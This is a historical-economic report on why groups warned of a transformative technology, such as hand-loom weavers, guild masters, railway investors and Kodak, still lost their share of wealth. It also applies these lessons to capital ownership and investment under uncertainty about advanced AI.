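# Why groups warned of a transformative technology still lose their share of wealth

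## What it means to be warned and still lose share

When a new technology changes how an economy produces things, the people who did well under the old methods often end up with a smaller share of total wealth. This has happened even to groups that had years or generations of warning, including some that were rich, organised and close to government.

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of group. The masters of Europe's craft guilds, whose members alone could legally practise a trade in their town, often recognised a threatening technique and fought it, but industry then grew up in places with weak guilds or none (Ogilvie, *The Economics of Guilds*, 2014). Britain's hand-loom weavers numbered close to a quarter of a million at their peak around 1810–20, according to Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016). *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson,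 2024) estimates that their real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. The landed gentry owned land, the main asset of an agricultural economy, and dominated British politics in the eighteenth century, yet their share of the nation's wealth shrank as industry grew. Among established firms, the usual example is Eastman Kodak, which once held 28% of the North American market for digital cameras and still ended up in bankruptcy protection (King, *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, 2017).

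Economists have lately asked the same question about nearly everybody, since most people's main asset is their ability to work. In an 1821 letter that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, David Ricardo wrote that if machinery could do all the work of labour, there would be no demand for labour. Trammell and Patel build a forecast on that possibility in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Up to now, they argue, production has needed both labour and capital, so when the rich accumulated more machines, each extra machine earned less and workers earned more. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, would end this correction. Nearly all income would then go to owners of capital, and who owned what at the time of the change would matter for a very long time.

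The forecast is contentious. Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies to two of its claims, that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that little except a global tax on capital could then contain inequality. Some AI researchers have turned to remedies. Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) sorts the main proposals for sharing wealth universally once AI reaches human level. Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) reports that 69% of those surveyed supported one such remedy, making AI companies hand half their stock to a public wealth fund.

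### Terms

In business research, an incumbent is a firm that sold the previous generation of a product. *The Incumbent's Curse* (Chandy and Tellis, 2000) uses this definition to study who introduces radical innovations. This report also covers weavers and landowners, so here an incumbent is any person, group or firm whose income or standing depends on a technology or asset that something new is about to replace.

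A forewarned group knows that a change is coming but may know little else about it. Ogilvie quotes a fourteenth-century Catalan writer who reasoned that a shoemaker with new tools, making 70 shoes a day where others made 20, would ruin one or two hundred other shoemakers. The writer described the harm quite precisely but didn't specify the date, the kind of tool or who would own it, all of which an investor would have needed to know.

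Capturing wealth from a new technology means owning part of what it creates. A family that bought cheaper cotton shirts benefited from the power loom, but the mill owner captured wealth from it. Inventors don't always capture wealth either. Acemoglu and Johnson note that Richard Arkwright grew very rich from cotton spinning, while Samuel Crompton, whose spinning mule cut the labour needed to spin yarn to a small fraction, died poor.

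Economists use "rent" to mean income above what it takes to keep a person or an asset in its present use. In 1768 a Manchester weaver and a building labourer earned about the same. For roughly twenty years from the late 1790s, the weaver earned more, and Allen calls the difference a rent on a skill that had become scarce. Guild masters drew their rents from a legal monopoly. Both kinds of rent depend on scarcity and disappear if somebody finds a way round it, which high rents give people a reason to do. Allen argues that the weavers' good earnings made even a slow, crude power loom worth developing, because each hour of weaving it saved was worth more.

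A complementary asset is something a firm needs, besides a new technology itself, to make money from that technology, such as a sales network, a site or a library of typefaces. Chandy and Tellis list several that established firms tend to have: knowledge of customers, their trust, and easier access to distributors. An established firm with such an asset has something to sell to newcomers, or a head start if it adopts the technology itself.

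Institutional lock-in occurs when laws, contracts, rules or customs keep a group's wealth or effort in its old use. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, by Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives two modern examples. The American Bar Association limits how many hours of online courses a law school can offer without losing its accreditation, so law schools could respond to online rivals only in part. Until 1978, regulation limited price competition among American airlines, whatever their managers thought of cheaper carriers.

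### Share and level

A group's level is the amount it has. Its share is the fraction of the total that this amount makes up. One can rise while the other falls, and a good deal of confusion about "declining" groups comes from mixing them up. The arithmetic is short:

final share = starting share × (group's growth factor ÷ economy's growth factor)

A growth factor is wealth at the end divided by wealth at the start. Suppose a group owns 60% of all wealth and its holdings grow 1% a year while total wealth grows 2%. After 100 years, the group's growth factor is 1.01^100, or about 2.7, and the growth factor for total wealth is 1.02^100, or about 7.2. The group is 2.7 times as rich as when it started, but its share has fallen to 60% × 2.7 ÷ 7.2, or about 22%.

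The same example also shows how little of the new wealth the group gets. If the starting total is 100, the group has 60. A century later the total is about 724 and the group has 162. The economy has added 624, and the group has captured 102 of it, or around 16%. It needed 60% of the new wealth to keep its 60% share. By the end, the original 100 is only about a seventh of all wealth, so owning most of it no longer gives the group a large share of the total.

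How fast the share falls depends on the gap between the two growth rates. A gap of one percentage point, as above, halves the share about every 70 years. If the economy grew 20% a year and the group's wealth 10%, the share would halve in about eight years, even though the group's wealth would more than double in that time.

The group's growth rate here means the growth of its wealth after spending, taxes and gifts. A family that earns 5% on its property and spends four-fifths of that income grows at 1%, so it will lose share in an economy growing at 2% even if it makes no bad investments. The result also depends on who is counted. A landed family that sells a farm and buys railway shares has left the class of landowners but has not become poorer, so a class's share of wealth can differ from the share held by the people who once belonged to it.

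Whether a falling share is a misfortune depends on what the group wanted. Trammell and Patel distinguish caring about one's place in the future distribution from caring about one's absolute budget, and they offer their advice on saving early and taking unusual risks to people who care about their place. For firms, pursuing share can be a mistake. Willy Shih, a former Kodak executive whose view King reports, argues that Kodak should have thought harder about what winning in digital cameras was worth, since a business with no film to sell has thin margins. The hand-loom weavers lost by either measure, because they also became poorer in absolute terms.

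### Six explanations and what would count against them

Four explanations for the loss of share come up repeatedly: poor information, weak coordination, lack of capital and institutional lock-in. Economic theory adds two more, attachment to existing profits and having nothing to buy.

The information explanation is that the warning was too vague to use. A landowner in 1780 might have expected machinery to matter without being able to tell which cotton mill would make a fortune and which would fail. A group that stayed out even though it could see which machines and firms were succeeding and had the means to invest would be evidence against this explanation. Some newcomers did get rich, but that isn't evidence against it, because when many people guess, a few will be right by chance.

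A group can also lose share because its members fail to coordinate. They might all gain if they pooled their money, bargained together or withheld something the newcomers needed, but each does even better by leaving the effort to the others. The law can make this worse. British workers in the early Industrial Revolution had no political voice and no right to bargain collectively, and Acemoglu and Johnson think this was critical to why they did not share in the gains. If poor coordination explains the loss, well-organised groups should have kept their share. Guilds were very well organised, so they are the obvious place to look for counterexamples.

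A group may also lose share because it lacks the money to act on a warning. Cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee, which reported in 1780, that "the Jennyes are in the Hands of the Poor" while rich men generally held the patent machines. A jenny was a small spinning machine that fitted in a cottage. The patent machines ran in factories, and even a spinner who foresaw the change could not have afforded one. This explanation fails for any group that had plenty of wealth, or could borrow, and still lost share. It would also be weaker if groups without capital regularly managed to buy in.

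Under institutional lock-in, owners have wealth but cannot move it, or can do so only by giving up something else. The best way to test whether a rule caused a loss is to compare places. Ogilvie points out that the same craft could have strong guilds in one part of Europe and none in another, with no sign that the places with strong guilds innovated more. The same method works for other rules. If people free of a rule lost as much as people bound by it, or if repeal changed nothing, the rule was probably not the cause.

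An incumbent with the knowledge, money and freedom to adopt a technology may still have less reason to do so than a newcomer. Suppose the old product earns a firm 100 a year, and the new one would replace it and earn 120. The firm gains only 20 by switching, while a newcomer with no old product gains the full 120. Economists call this the replacement effect, and Chandy and Tellis cite models in which the incumbent maximises its profit by holding back even though the new product is more profitable. They add that such models do not fully account for the possibility that the old market will vanish. The explanation would be weaker if incumbents with large profits at stake adopted early, or if those with hardly any profits at stake held back just as much.

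The last explanation is that nobody could buy shares in the eventual winners in advance. The firms that would own the new wealth did not exist yet, or their owners were not selling. Trammell and Patel observe that founders, early employees and private investors hold most young companies during their fastest growth, and most savers cannot invest. It would be evidence against this explanation if incumbents had declined to buy shares in the eventual winners when they were on open sale, early and at ordinary prices.

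A group can face several of these obstacles in turn. A weaver who learned which mill would prosper would still have needed money, and then an owner willing to sell. So if a group lost share without facing one of the obstacles, that obstacle was not necessary for the loss, though it may have contributed to losses elsewhere. Some owners may also have understood the choice and preferred to spend.

### The selection problem

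Almost every case above is famous because the incumbent lost. Comparing such cases will produce explanations for losing, but it won't show how often incumbents in the same position did fine.

The best-documented illustration comes from business. Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation holds that well-run firms fail because they attend to their best customers and ignore simpler, cheaper products that later take over the market. In a study published in MIT Sloan Management Review, King and Baatartogtokh questioned experts on each of the 77 examples in Christensen's first two books. Christensen and his co-author had picked these examples to illustrate the theory, so the sample favoured it. Even so, the study found that incumbents lost substantial market share in only about 62% of the cases. In 39%, the experts doubted that the incumbents could have responded at all. Only seven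 cases, or 9%, had all four elements of the theory: incumbents that were steadily improving their products, had overshot what customers needed, could have responded, and lost substantial market share.

Joshua Gans argued in *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (Digitopoly, 2015) that the first element defines where the theory applies and is not one of its predictions. He seems right, but removing the 24 cases that lacked this element raises the figure only from 9% to 13%, or seven out of 53.

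Chandy and Tellis chose their cases without regard to who had won. They started from consumer and office product categories that sold more than a million units in 1994, traced the important innovations in each back as far as 1850, and had three experts rate how radical each one was. Of the 53 innovations that qualified as radical, incumbents had introduced 47% and outsiders 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes more recent research by J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul, which finds incumbents more likely than smaller firms to pursue technological opportunities and more likely to succeed. Both results are evidence against treating failure as normal for incumbents, but neither shows who ended up with the wealth, since the first firm to sell a product is often not the one that profits from it.

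The record of warnings is also subject to selection bias, because people remember the ones that came true. In 2003 Christensen and his co-author predicted that ultrasound would disrupt radiation imaging. Instead, radiation imaging improved, MRI arrived, and ultrasound settled into specialised uses such as prenatal care. Christensen had earlier warned makers of 2.5-inch disk drives about the 1.8-inch format, which manufacturers no longer produce. The incumbents who ignored these forecasts were right to do so, and they do not appear in lists of groups that were warned and failed to act.

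A partial remedy is to compare each loser with one that faced the same change and fared differently. Kodak's main rival, Fujifilm, had the same reason to fear digital photography. It made some digital cameras, but it also used its skill with chemicals and thin films to make coatings for flat-panel displays. When King wrote in 2017, Fujifilm was a $21 billion business, and digital cameras made up about 5% of its sales.

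## Information: knowing that change is coming but not when or who will gain

A complete warning about a new technology would cover whether it will displace the old way of doing things (direction), when it will start to earn money (timing), how much it will earn in total (size), and which people or firms will own those earnings (winners).

People who know only the direction can be right about a technology and still lose money on it. Two short calculations show how much.

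### What it costs to know only the direction

Suppose an investor is certain that a new industry will succeed and that one of 50 young firms will dominate it. She can't tell which, so she puts 100 into each, or 5,000 in total. Her 100 in the winning firm becomes 3,000, and the other 49 firms fail. She has lost 40% of her money, although she was right about the technology and owned the winner from the start.

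She paid too much for each firm. If a winning firm returns thirty times the stake, the stake is a fair price only if the firm has a 1 in 30 chance of winning. To break even on fifty firms at that price, she needed about 1.7 winners, but the industry had room for one. Even without identifying the winner, she would have broken even by ruling out 20 of the losers and made 20% by ruling out 25. Knowing the industry's eventual value would also have helped, since 5,000 is too much to pay for an industry that will be worth 3,000.

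Buying too early costs an investor the return the money could have earned elsewhere. At 8% a year, money grows to about 3.2 times its original value in 15 years (1.08^15 ≈ 3.17). An investor who buys 15 years too early and earns nothing in the meantime therefore needs a payoff about 3.2 times as large, per dollar invested, as someone who buys just before the payoff. The multiple is about 1.5 for an investor who is five years early and about 10 for one who is thirty years early.

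The two errors multiply. If the investor in 50 firms also had to wait 15 years, she would have 3,000, where ordinary investments would have given her almost 15,900. To match that, the winning firm would have had to return about 159 times her stake in it. Early buyers often pay less, and a low enough price makes up for any wait. But she can't tell whether a price is low enough without some idea of when the gains will come and how large they will be.

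### Railway investors in the 1840s

Investors in Britain's railway boom of the mid-1840s were right that railways would transform British transport. Yet shareholders suffered a large loss of value as the network expanded, according to *Managerial failure in mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015).

Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, examined extensive investor records and found very few naive investors, contrary to the popular explanation that the boom drew in people who knew nothing about investing. They also found that railway insiders, who were accused of cheating the public, had invested substantial capital and did no better than other experienced investors. This counts against the idea that the winners could be known in advance. Insiders should have known the routes and the rival schemes as well as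 anybody, so any advantage in picking winners ought to have shown up in their returns.

Campbell (2012), in *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, found that share prices reflected short-term changes in dividends, but that investors could not predict changes further ahead. He calls the investors myopic but rational, meaning that they acted sensibly on expectations that were accurate only in the short run.

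The way companies sold their shares made errors of timing more dangerous. A buyer paid a small deposit and owed the rest when the company called for it. An investor who was right about a railway's eventual traffic might still have to sell if a call came before the traffic did. If the deposit was a tenth of the full price, a 10% rise in the value of the fully paid share doubled the buyer's money and a 10% fall wiped it out. *Deriving the railway mania* (Campbell, 2013) argues that these partly paid shares amplified the boom and that the later calls for money pushed prices down.

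Established railway companies could see rivals planning lines into their territory. They responded by promoting new routes and merging with other companies, but their financial performance still declined. Campbell and Turner see this response as defensive rather than as bad management, and think that standing still might have been worse.

Not everyone accepts that these investors were rational. *Railway Mania (1840s Britain)* quotes a 2010 study by Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician and financial historian, who sees the episode as "a convincing demonstration of market inefficiency" and counts Charles Darwin among the investors. The two sides disagree about whether investors used the available information well, but on either view, investors had no reliable knowledge of what railways would earn in the long run.

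Past experience was also a poor guide. An earlier British railway boom, in the 1830s, had also ended in a price collapse, but money kept flowing into construction, prices recovered, and investors eventually earned above-market returns. Anyone who concluded that railway shareholders only needed patience would have been badly wrong ten years later.

### Can investors see the crash coming?

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model in which sensible investors go through a boom and a crash without being able to predict either. A new technology appears in an economy that runs on an old one. Nobody knows how much it will change productivity, which here means yearly output per unit of capital, and at first a loss is as likely as a gain. People therefore try the technology on a small scale, watch the results, and convert the whole economy only if the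 gain they expect is large enough:

expected gain ≥ −ln(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

Here κ is the fraction of capital that conversion uses up, γ measures how much people dislike risk, σ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A is roughly the number of years left to enjoy it. The part before the plus sign covers the cost of converting, and the part after it compensates for uncertainty about the gain.

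*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) uses baseline values that include a conversion cost of 10%, a risk aversion of 4 and an initial uncertainty of four percentage points. If A is 10, the expected productivity gain from the technology has to be about 3.5 points before anybody should convert. Halving the uncertainty lowers that threshold to about 1.7 points. People can therefore be right to hold back from a technology they think is probably good.

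Share prices move this way because the kind of risk changes. While few firms use the technology, its failure would hurt only those firms, and investors can protect themselves by holding other assets. As widespread adoption becomes more likely, the technology's success or failure increasingly affects everybody's wealth. Holding other assets then no longer protects investors, so they demand a higher return for holding the shares. If they expect a share to pay 200 in ten years and want a return of 6% a year, they will pay about 112 for it. If good news raises the expected payment to 220 but they now want 10% a year, they will pay only about 85.

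In the model, good news about profits pushes prices up at first, but later the higher return that investors require outweighs it and pushes prices down. Nobody in the model expects the fall, and the pattern is visible only afterwards. Across all technologies, including those that never catch on, investors earn a fair return for the risk. Historians see so many crashes partly because they study the technologies that caught on. Even someone who knew that a technology would catch on could lose their gains when the price fell, unless they also knew when to sell.

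Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on the internet and on American railways. For the internet, they used the NASDAQ index to represent new-technology firms and the New York and American exchanges to represent the rest. Between 1997 and 2002, NASDAQ's beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the market, doubled. Volatility tripled on NASDAQ and doubled on the older exchanges. Both indexes hit bottom in 2002, and American productivity growth then sped up sharply, as the model predicts when a technology is widely adopted. For railways, they found that share prices fell before and during 1857, that railway shares fell further than others, and that the railway beta rose sharply in the 1850s. They infer that railways were adopted on a large scale around 1857, soon after they began expanding west of the Mississippi. If so, investors had spent more than two decades unsure whether railways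 would be widely adopted.

Gutierrez and Ready, however, doubt the mechanism. They reran the model with its original code and found that the crash appears only in a simplified version, where the economy must decide on a preset date whether to adopt. Just before that date, a little good news can change the decision from never adopting to adopting immediately, so the risk jumps. When people can adopt at any time, good news brings adoption forward gradually and share prices keep rising. Pástor and Veronesi missed this because, for the flexible version, they reported the ratio of market value to book value, which falls even though prices do not.

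The internet evidence also fits less well than it first appears. If rising risk caused the crash, prices should have fallen while expected profits were still rising. But Gutierrez and Ready found that NASDAQ firms' profitability was dropping steeply at the time. This seems to me the more damaging objection, because it suggests a simpler explanation, that investors had overestimated how much the firms would earn, or how soon.

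### When investors know who will lose

Investors can sometimes tell which companies a new technology will hurt long before they can buy shares in the ones that will gain. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, use this idea to explain a long slump in American share prices. The stock market's total value was more than GDP in 1972, but by 1974 it had fallen to 45% of GDP, where it stayed for about a decade. It then rose steadily to more than twice GDP by 2000.

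In *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999) argue that by early 1973 investors could see that information technology was coming and that the big listed companies were not ready for it. Those companies' share prices fell at once, because share prices reflect expected future earnings. The firms that would bring in the new technology mostly arrived after the mid-1980s. Greenwood and Jovanovic add that an innovator takes time to reach the stock market, either by listing shares or by selling itself to a listed company.

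A warning that everybody receives together is almost useless to an incumbent's shareholders, because buyers have heard it too and will pay only the reduced price. The shareholders also did not receive all of the market's later recovery, since part of its value in 2000 belonged to firms that had not existed in 1974. An investor who understood all this in 1973 could, with luck, have sold early, but could not yet have bought shares in the new firms.

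The evidence comes from one country and one episode, and the slump coincided with the oil crisis. Hobijn and Jovanovic argue that their account explains facts that oil prices, higher volatility and bubbles do not. But they assume that investors foresaw the change by early 1973, and we can't tell what investors were thinking from a fall in share prices alone.

### Why waiting for certainty also fails

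An incumbent that waits for the doubt to clear before buying the obvious winners will pay more for them, because prices rise as success becomes more likely. Suppose an industry will be worth 1,000 if its technology succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a 10% chance of success, a fair price for the whole industry is 100. With a 95% chance, it is 950, and a buyer at that price makes only about 5% if the technology succeeds.

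A family that waits to see whether a technology succeeds before investing in it can keep all its wealth and still lose share. Suppose the new industry is selling for 100 and everything else in the economy is worth 900. A family with 10, all in old assets, owns 1% of the total. If the technology succeeds and the industry's value rises to 1,000, total wealth becomes 1,900 and the family's 10 is only about 0.5% of it. Buying into the industry at that price won't restore the family's old share.

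A family that had put 9 into old assets and 1 into the new industry would have ended up with 19, still 1% of all wealth. It would also have kept its 1% if the technology had failed. Owning the same share of every asset requires no forecast, whereas staying out of the new industry amounts to a bet against the technology. But the method depends on buying a share of the whole industry at the early price, and many young firms don't sell shares to the public.

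### How uncertain AI still is

People who take AI seriously now largely agree on the direction of change but disagree about its timing. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

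The year's evidence twice surprised the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's middle estimate for when coding would be fully automated moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The group revised its forecasts again in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues at the project calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%.

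Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. They are also less convinced that AI is close to automating research. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

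An investor could accept both forecasts, that capabilities will arrive early and that adoption will be slow. Profits might then come long after the breakthrough, and a 15-year gap would again give the multiple of 3.2. An investor still couldn't tell from them which companies will earn the profits, or whether competition will pass most of the gains to customers.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has raised both problems. In a November speech, he said that returns might match investors' hopes but take longer to arrive, as happened with electricity (Alencar, 2026, *Bailey warns AI may not ‘live up’ to market expectations*). A month earlier, he had said that everybody in AI was "currently priced to be a winner" (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*). He gave the example of Netscape, which led the early internet and no longer exists. Investors had priced the 50 firms in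 the same way, as if more of them could win than the industry could support.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. Share prices had recently dropped, but the Bank still considered them high on some measures and heavily dependent on the expected AI profits, according to now財經's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in one week, then soon regained part of it. Such warnings mean that anyone buying shares today is paying in advance for a good deal of success, though they give no reason to expect a crash on any particular date.

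### How much ignorance can explain

Ignorance of when a change will come and who will gain from it explains well why few individuals grow rich from a change that many people saw coming. It also explains how a family can back the right technology and still be ruined, because it chose the wrong company or invested borrowed money at the wrong time.

Ignorance explains much less well why a whole group loses share. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, with some members buying too little of the new industry and others too much. If prices are fair, a group that guesses blindly will earn about the same average return as everybody else. Ignorance alone would shrink the group's share only if the newcomers were better informed, and the railway insiders' ordinary returns are evidence against that, at least for one boom.

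Uncertainty can still steadily reduce a group's share of wealth by making the group too cautious. Investors normally earn a higher return for bearing risk, and people who avoid risky investments give that up. If caution makes a group's wealth grow three percentage points a year more slowly than total wealth, its share will halve in about 24 years. But better information about the direction of change would not necessarily prevent this loss, because it comes from disliking risk.

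Ignorance also cannot explain losses that continue after the winners are known. By the time Parliament heard evidence about the hand-loom weavers in the 1830s, the weavers already knew that power looms would replace hand looms, but they had no money to buy power looms.

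## Hand-loom weavers: a skill that lost its price and no capital to replace it

Until the 1780s, spinning was the slow part of making cotton cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. Crompton's mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn still had to be woven on hand looms, so manufacturers competed for people who could weave.

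The same machines destroyed hand spinning. Schneider, in *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, estimates that hand spinning had employed up to 20% of women and children by about 1770. Some spinners became weavers, though Allen describes the new weaving work as mainly men's. Weavers in 1790 could therefore see what machines had done to another cottage trade.

The table gives the main figures for cotton weaving, which Acemoglu and Johnson take mostly from parliamentary inquiries and a 1910 compilation of wages. A shilling (s) was 12 pence (d), and a pound was 20 shillings.

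| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Weekly earnings | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | disputed | experimental only |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20s | few |
| 1813 | 212,000 | above 10s | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8s 3d | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 200,000–250,000 | 6s 3d | at least 100,000 |

Estimates for the weavers' good years differ a lot. Acemoglu and Johnson date them from about 1780 to 1800 and repeat a suggestion that weavers then earned 40s for a four-day week. Allen works back from the price of cloth and puts their start later, in the late 1790s. The estimates differ partly because manufacturers paid by the piece, so earnings varied with the cloth, the town and the weaver's effort. Weavers petitioning for help also had a reason to exaggerate.

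Nobody seriously disputes that the buying power of weavers' wages fell. A parliamentary committee worked out how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly wage would buy and averaged the four. The average fell from 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. By the 1830s, weavers were reportedly working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, yet there were about as many of them as ever.

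### How much of the fall the power loom explains

Hand-loom weavers' weekly earnings fell by 13s 9d between 1806 and 1830, and 11s 9d of that fall (85%) had happened by 1820, when power looms were still scarce. This timing fits badly with the usual account, given in the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), that the power loom spread through Britain between 1800 and 1820 and caused weavers' wages to collapse.

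The early power looms were also slow. Allen measures a loom's speed in picks per minute, a pick being one pass of the shuttle. Allowing for stoppages, a good hand weaver managed 65. The first power loom to cover its costs, which William Horrocks patented in 1803, ran at 35, and improvements raised this to about 65 over the next two decades. Power looms could also run for longer. If each ran 78 hours a week against the hand weaver's 47.5, one power loom in 1820 did the work of about 1.6 hand weavers. All 14,150 power looms together did the work of about 23,000 hand weavers, in a trade that had 240,000. In 1813, all the power looms together had done the work of at most 4,000.

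Most of the early fall in pay must have had a cause other than power looms. The number of hand weavers rose by 30% between 1806 and 1820 while their pay dropped by more than half, which usually means that the supply of workers grew faster than the demand for them. War also closed foreign markets for a time. Employers may have used the threat of power looms to push pay down before they had installed many, but that threat alone would not have brought another 56,000 people into the trade.

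The power loom mattered much more after 1820. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver. By 1833, on the same assumptions about hours, Britain's power looms could weave roughly as much as all its hand weavers. Pay therefore could not recover as it might have after an ordinary slump.

### What Parliament knew and why it refused

In 1807, more than 130,000 people signed a petition for a minimum wage, according to Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers*. George Rose, a minister, took the request to the House of Commons in May 1808. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, he said he was acting for the weavers, with their masters' consent, not because he thought a minimum wage proper. He proposed a minimum rate for each piece of work, only in places that had petitioned.

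Sir Robert Peel, a major cotton manufacturer, doubted that many masters agreed. He blamed the loss of foreign markets and said the masters were suffering more than the men. Davies Giddy argued that high wages had drawn too many people into weaving and that a guaranteed wage would lead parents to train even more children as weavers. The Chancellor of the Exchequer expected employers to keep only their best workers. Rose withdrew the bill. Nobody in the recorded debate mentioned power looms. That same month, 15,000 weavers met in Manchester to support the minimum wage, and the magistrates sent in soldiers, who killed one of the weavers.

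When weavers from Lancaster petitioned again in February 1809, Giddy wanted the House to dismiss the petition at once because he thought it kinder to end their hopes. Hansard records that members left it on the table instead, and they did nothing more. That year, Parliament awarded £10,000 to Edmund Cartwright, who had patented the first power loom and complained that others were infringing his patents.

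By 1811, petitioners from Manchester, Bolton and Scotland had prompted a committee to consider limiting entry to the trade, limiting machinery, and granting public money. The committee rejected all three in a report that appears in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*. It reasoned that any argument against new machines would once have applied to the loom, and that people should be free to sell their labour. It also argued that grants to a group under "temporary distress" would raise expectations that nobody could meet.

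Sixteen years later, another committee did not think the distress was temporary. The Select Committee on Emigration's *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, from 1827, describes the move to power looms as "still in gradual but certain progress" and offers little hope that better trade would bring the work back. The committee proposed spending £75,000, about £62 a family, to settle just over 1,200 families in North America, a tiny fraction of the trade.

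By 1827 at the latest, Parliament had an official warning that was right about the direction of change, but the warning had little effect. When the Commons reappointed a committee on the weavers in March 1835, Alexander Baring, the minister responsible for trade, admitted he had not attended the previous one because he thought little could be done, according to Hansard.

The main debate came later that year, when John Maxwell asked leave to introduce a bill for local boards to set pay rates. The masters' reasons for supporting the weavers are clearer here. William Gillon said that many respectable manufacturers had lost money on their stock when newcomers cut wages and undersold them (Hansard). A legal minimum would have protected these manufacturers as well as the weavers.

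John Bowring, who had many weavers among his constituents, made the fullest case against the bill. If the board set a rate of 10s, he argued, a starving weaver would still accept 9s. In Coventry, masters and men had agreed on a table of prices and abandoned it within a week. He also argued that higher pay for hand weaving would encourage manufacturers to buy power looms. Other opponents feared that every trade would ask for the same protection. The House refused leave to introduce the bill by 129 votes to 41.

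Bowring was probably right about the power looms. Allen calculates that, at weavers' 1800–14 wages, a power loom working with a machine that prepared the yarn needed to run at only 38 picks a minute to earn a 15% return. If weavers had earned no more than building labourers, it would have needed about 64 just to break even. Evidence from Ulster is consistent with this. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, but people there still wove it by hand in the 1840s, when local labour was very cheap.

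This was a good objection to a minimum wage, but not to other kinds of help. Gillon pointed out that Parliament had just voted £20 million to West Indian slave owners, and asked for the same sum for the weavers. Another member said that 800,000 people lived by weaving. At the emigration committee's cost per head, resettling them all would have taken about £9 million.

### The price of a mill

Allen estimates that the smallest efficient power-loom mill had 100 looms and cost £4,531, including £1,650 for the looms, £1,400 for the building and £750 for the steam engine. A weaver earning 20s a week in 1806 made £52 in a full year, so a mill cost 87 years' pay. At 1830 earnings, it would have cost nearly 280 years' pay.

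A hundred weavers who each saved a tenth of their £52 yearly pay could in principle have bought a mill together after about nine years, but each would have owned only a hundredth of it. Investors expected to earn 10–15% a year, and even at 15% the mill would have paid each weaver less than £7 a year. To replace £52 a year at that return, a weaver needed about £350 of capital. Saving a quarter of his pay, he would have taken 27 years to build up that much, or between 17 and 18 if his savings earned 5%. He would have had to start in the late 1790s, before anyone had a profitable power loom.

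By the time the warning was clear, weavers no longer earned enough to save, and they had little to borrow against. A mill owner could pledge his building and engine, but a weaver had only a cheap loom and a skill that was losing its value. Many country weavers also farmed a few acres, but the emigration committee found that they rented this land and paid the high rents partly from their weaving.

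Lack of capital therefore explains well why weavers did not become mill owners, but money would not necessarily have made them rich. Cartwright spent about £30,000 on his loom and never produced a commercially viable one, and a 400-loom mill that used his design was burnt down. A smaller investment might still have served as insurance if it had held its value while the price of weaving fell.

### Why so many stayed at the loom

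Hand weavers who could not buy a power loom had little chance of a job operating one. In 1820 power weaving employed only about 11,000 people, one for every 22 hand weavers, and mill owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less.

Maxwell told the Commons that unions in other trades pitied the weavers but would not admit them, for fear of being dragged down to the same wages. Weaving had no such barrier, and Bowring said that newcomers to the manufacturing towns, especially the Irish, learned it quickly. He added that a man who could throw a shuttle had some protection against starvation. So people whom other trades turned away could still become weavers, which increased the competition for work.

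Some hand work also remained. Cottontown, a local history site, notes that manufacturers with power looms went on employing hand weavers but laid them off first when trade was bad. This gave the manufacturers spare capacity without the expense of more machines.

Some weavers disliked factory work, although it paid more. In 1820, cotton factory workers earned about 10s 4d a week, a quarter more than hand weavers. Historians cited by Acemoglu and Johnson, including E.P. Thompson, argue that weavers stayed away because a mill meant fixed hours, close supervision and a loss of standing. A weaver at home could choose when to work and be with his family. The argument is more convincing for the 1830s than for earlier years, when mills offered few jobs. By 1835, according to Bowring, farm labourers were moving to districts that were short of power-loom workers. Hand weavers were already half-trained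 for this work, so either they did not want the jobs or mill owners preferred not to hire them.

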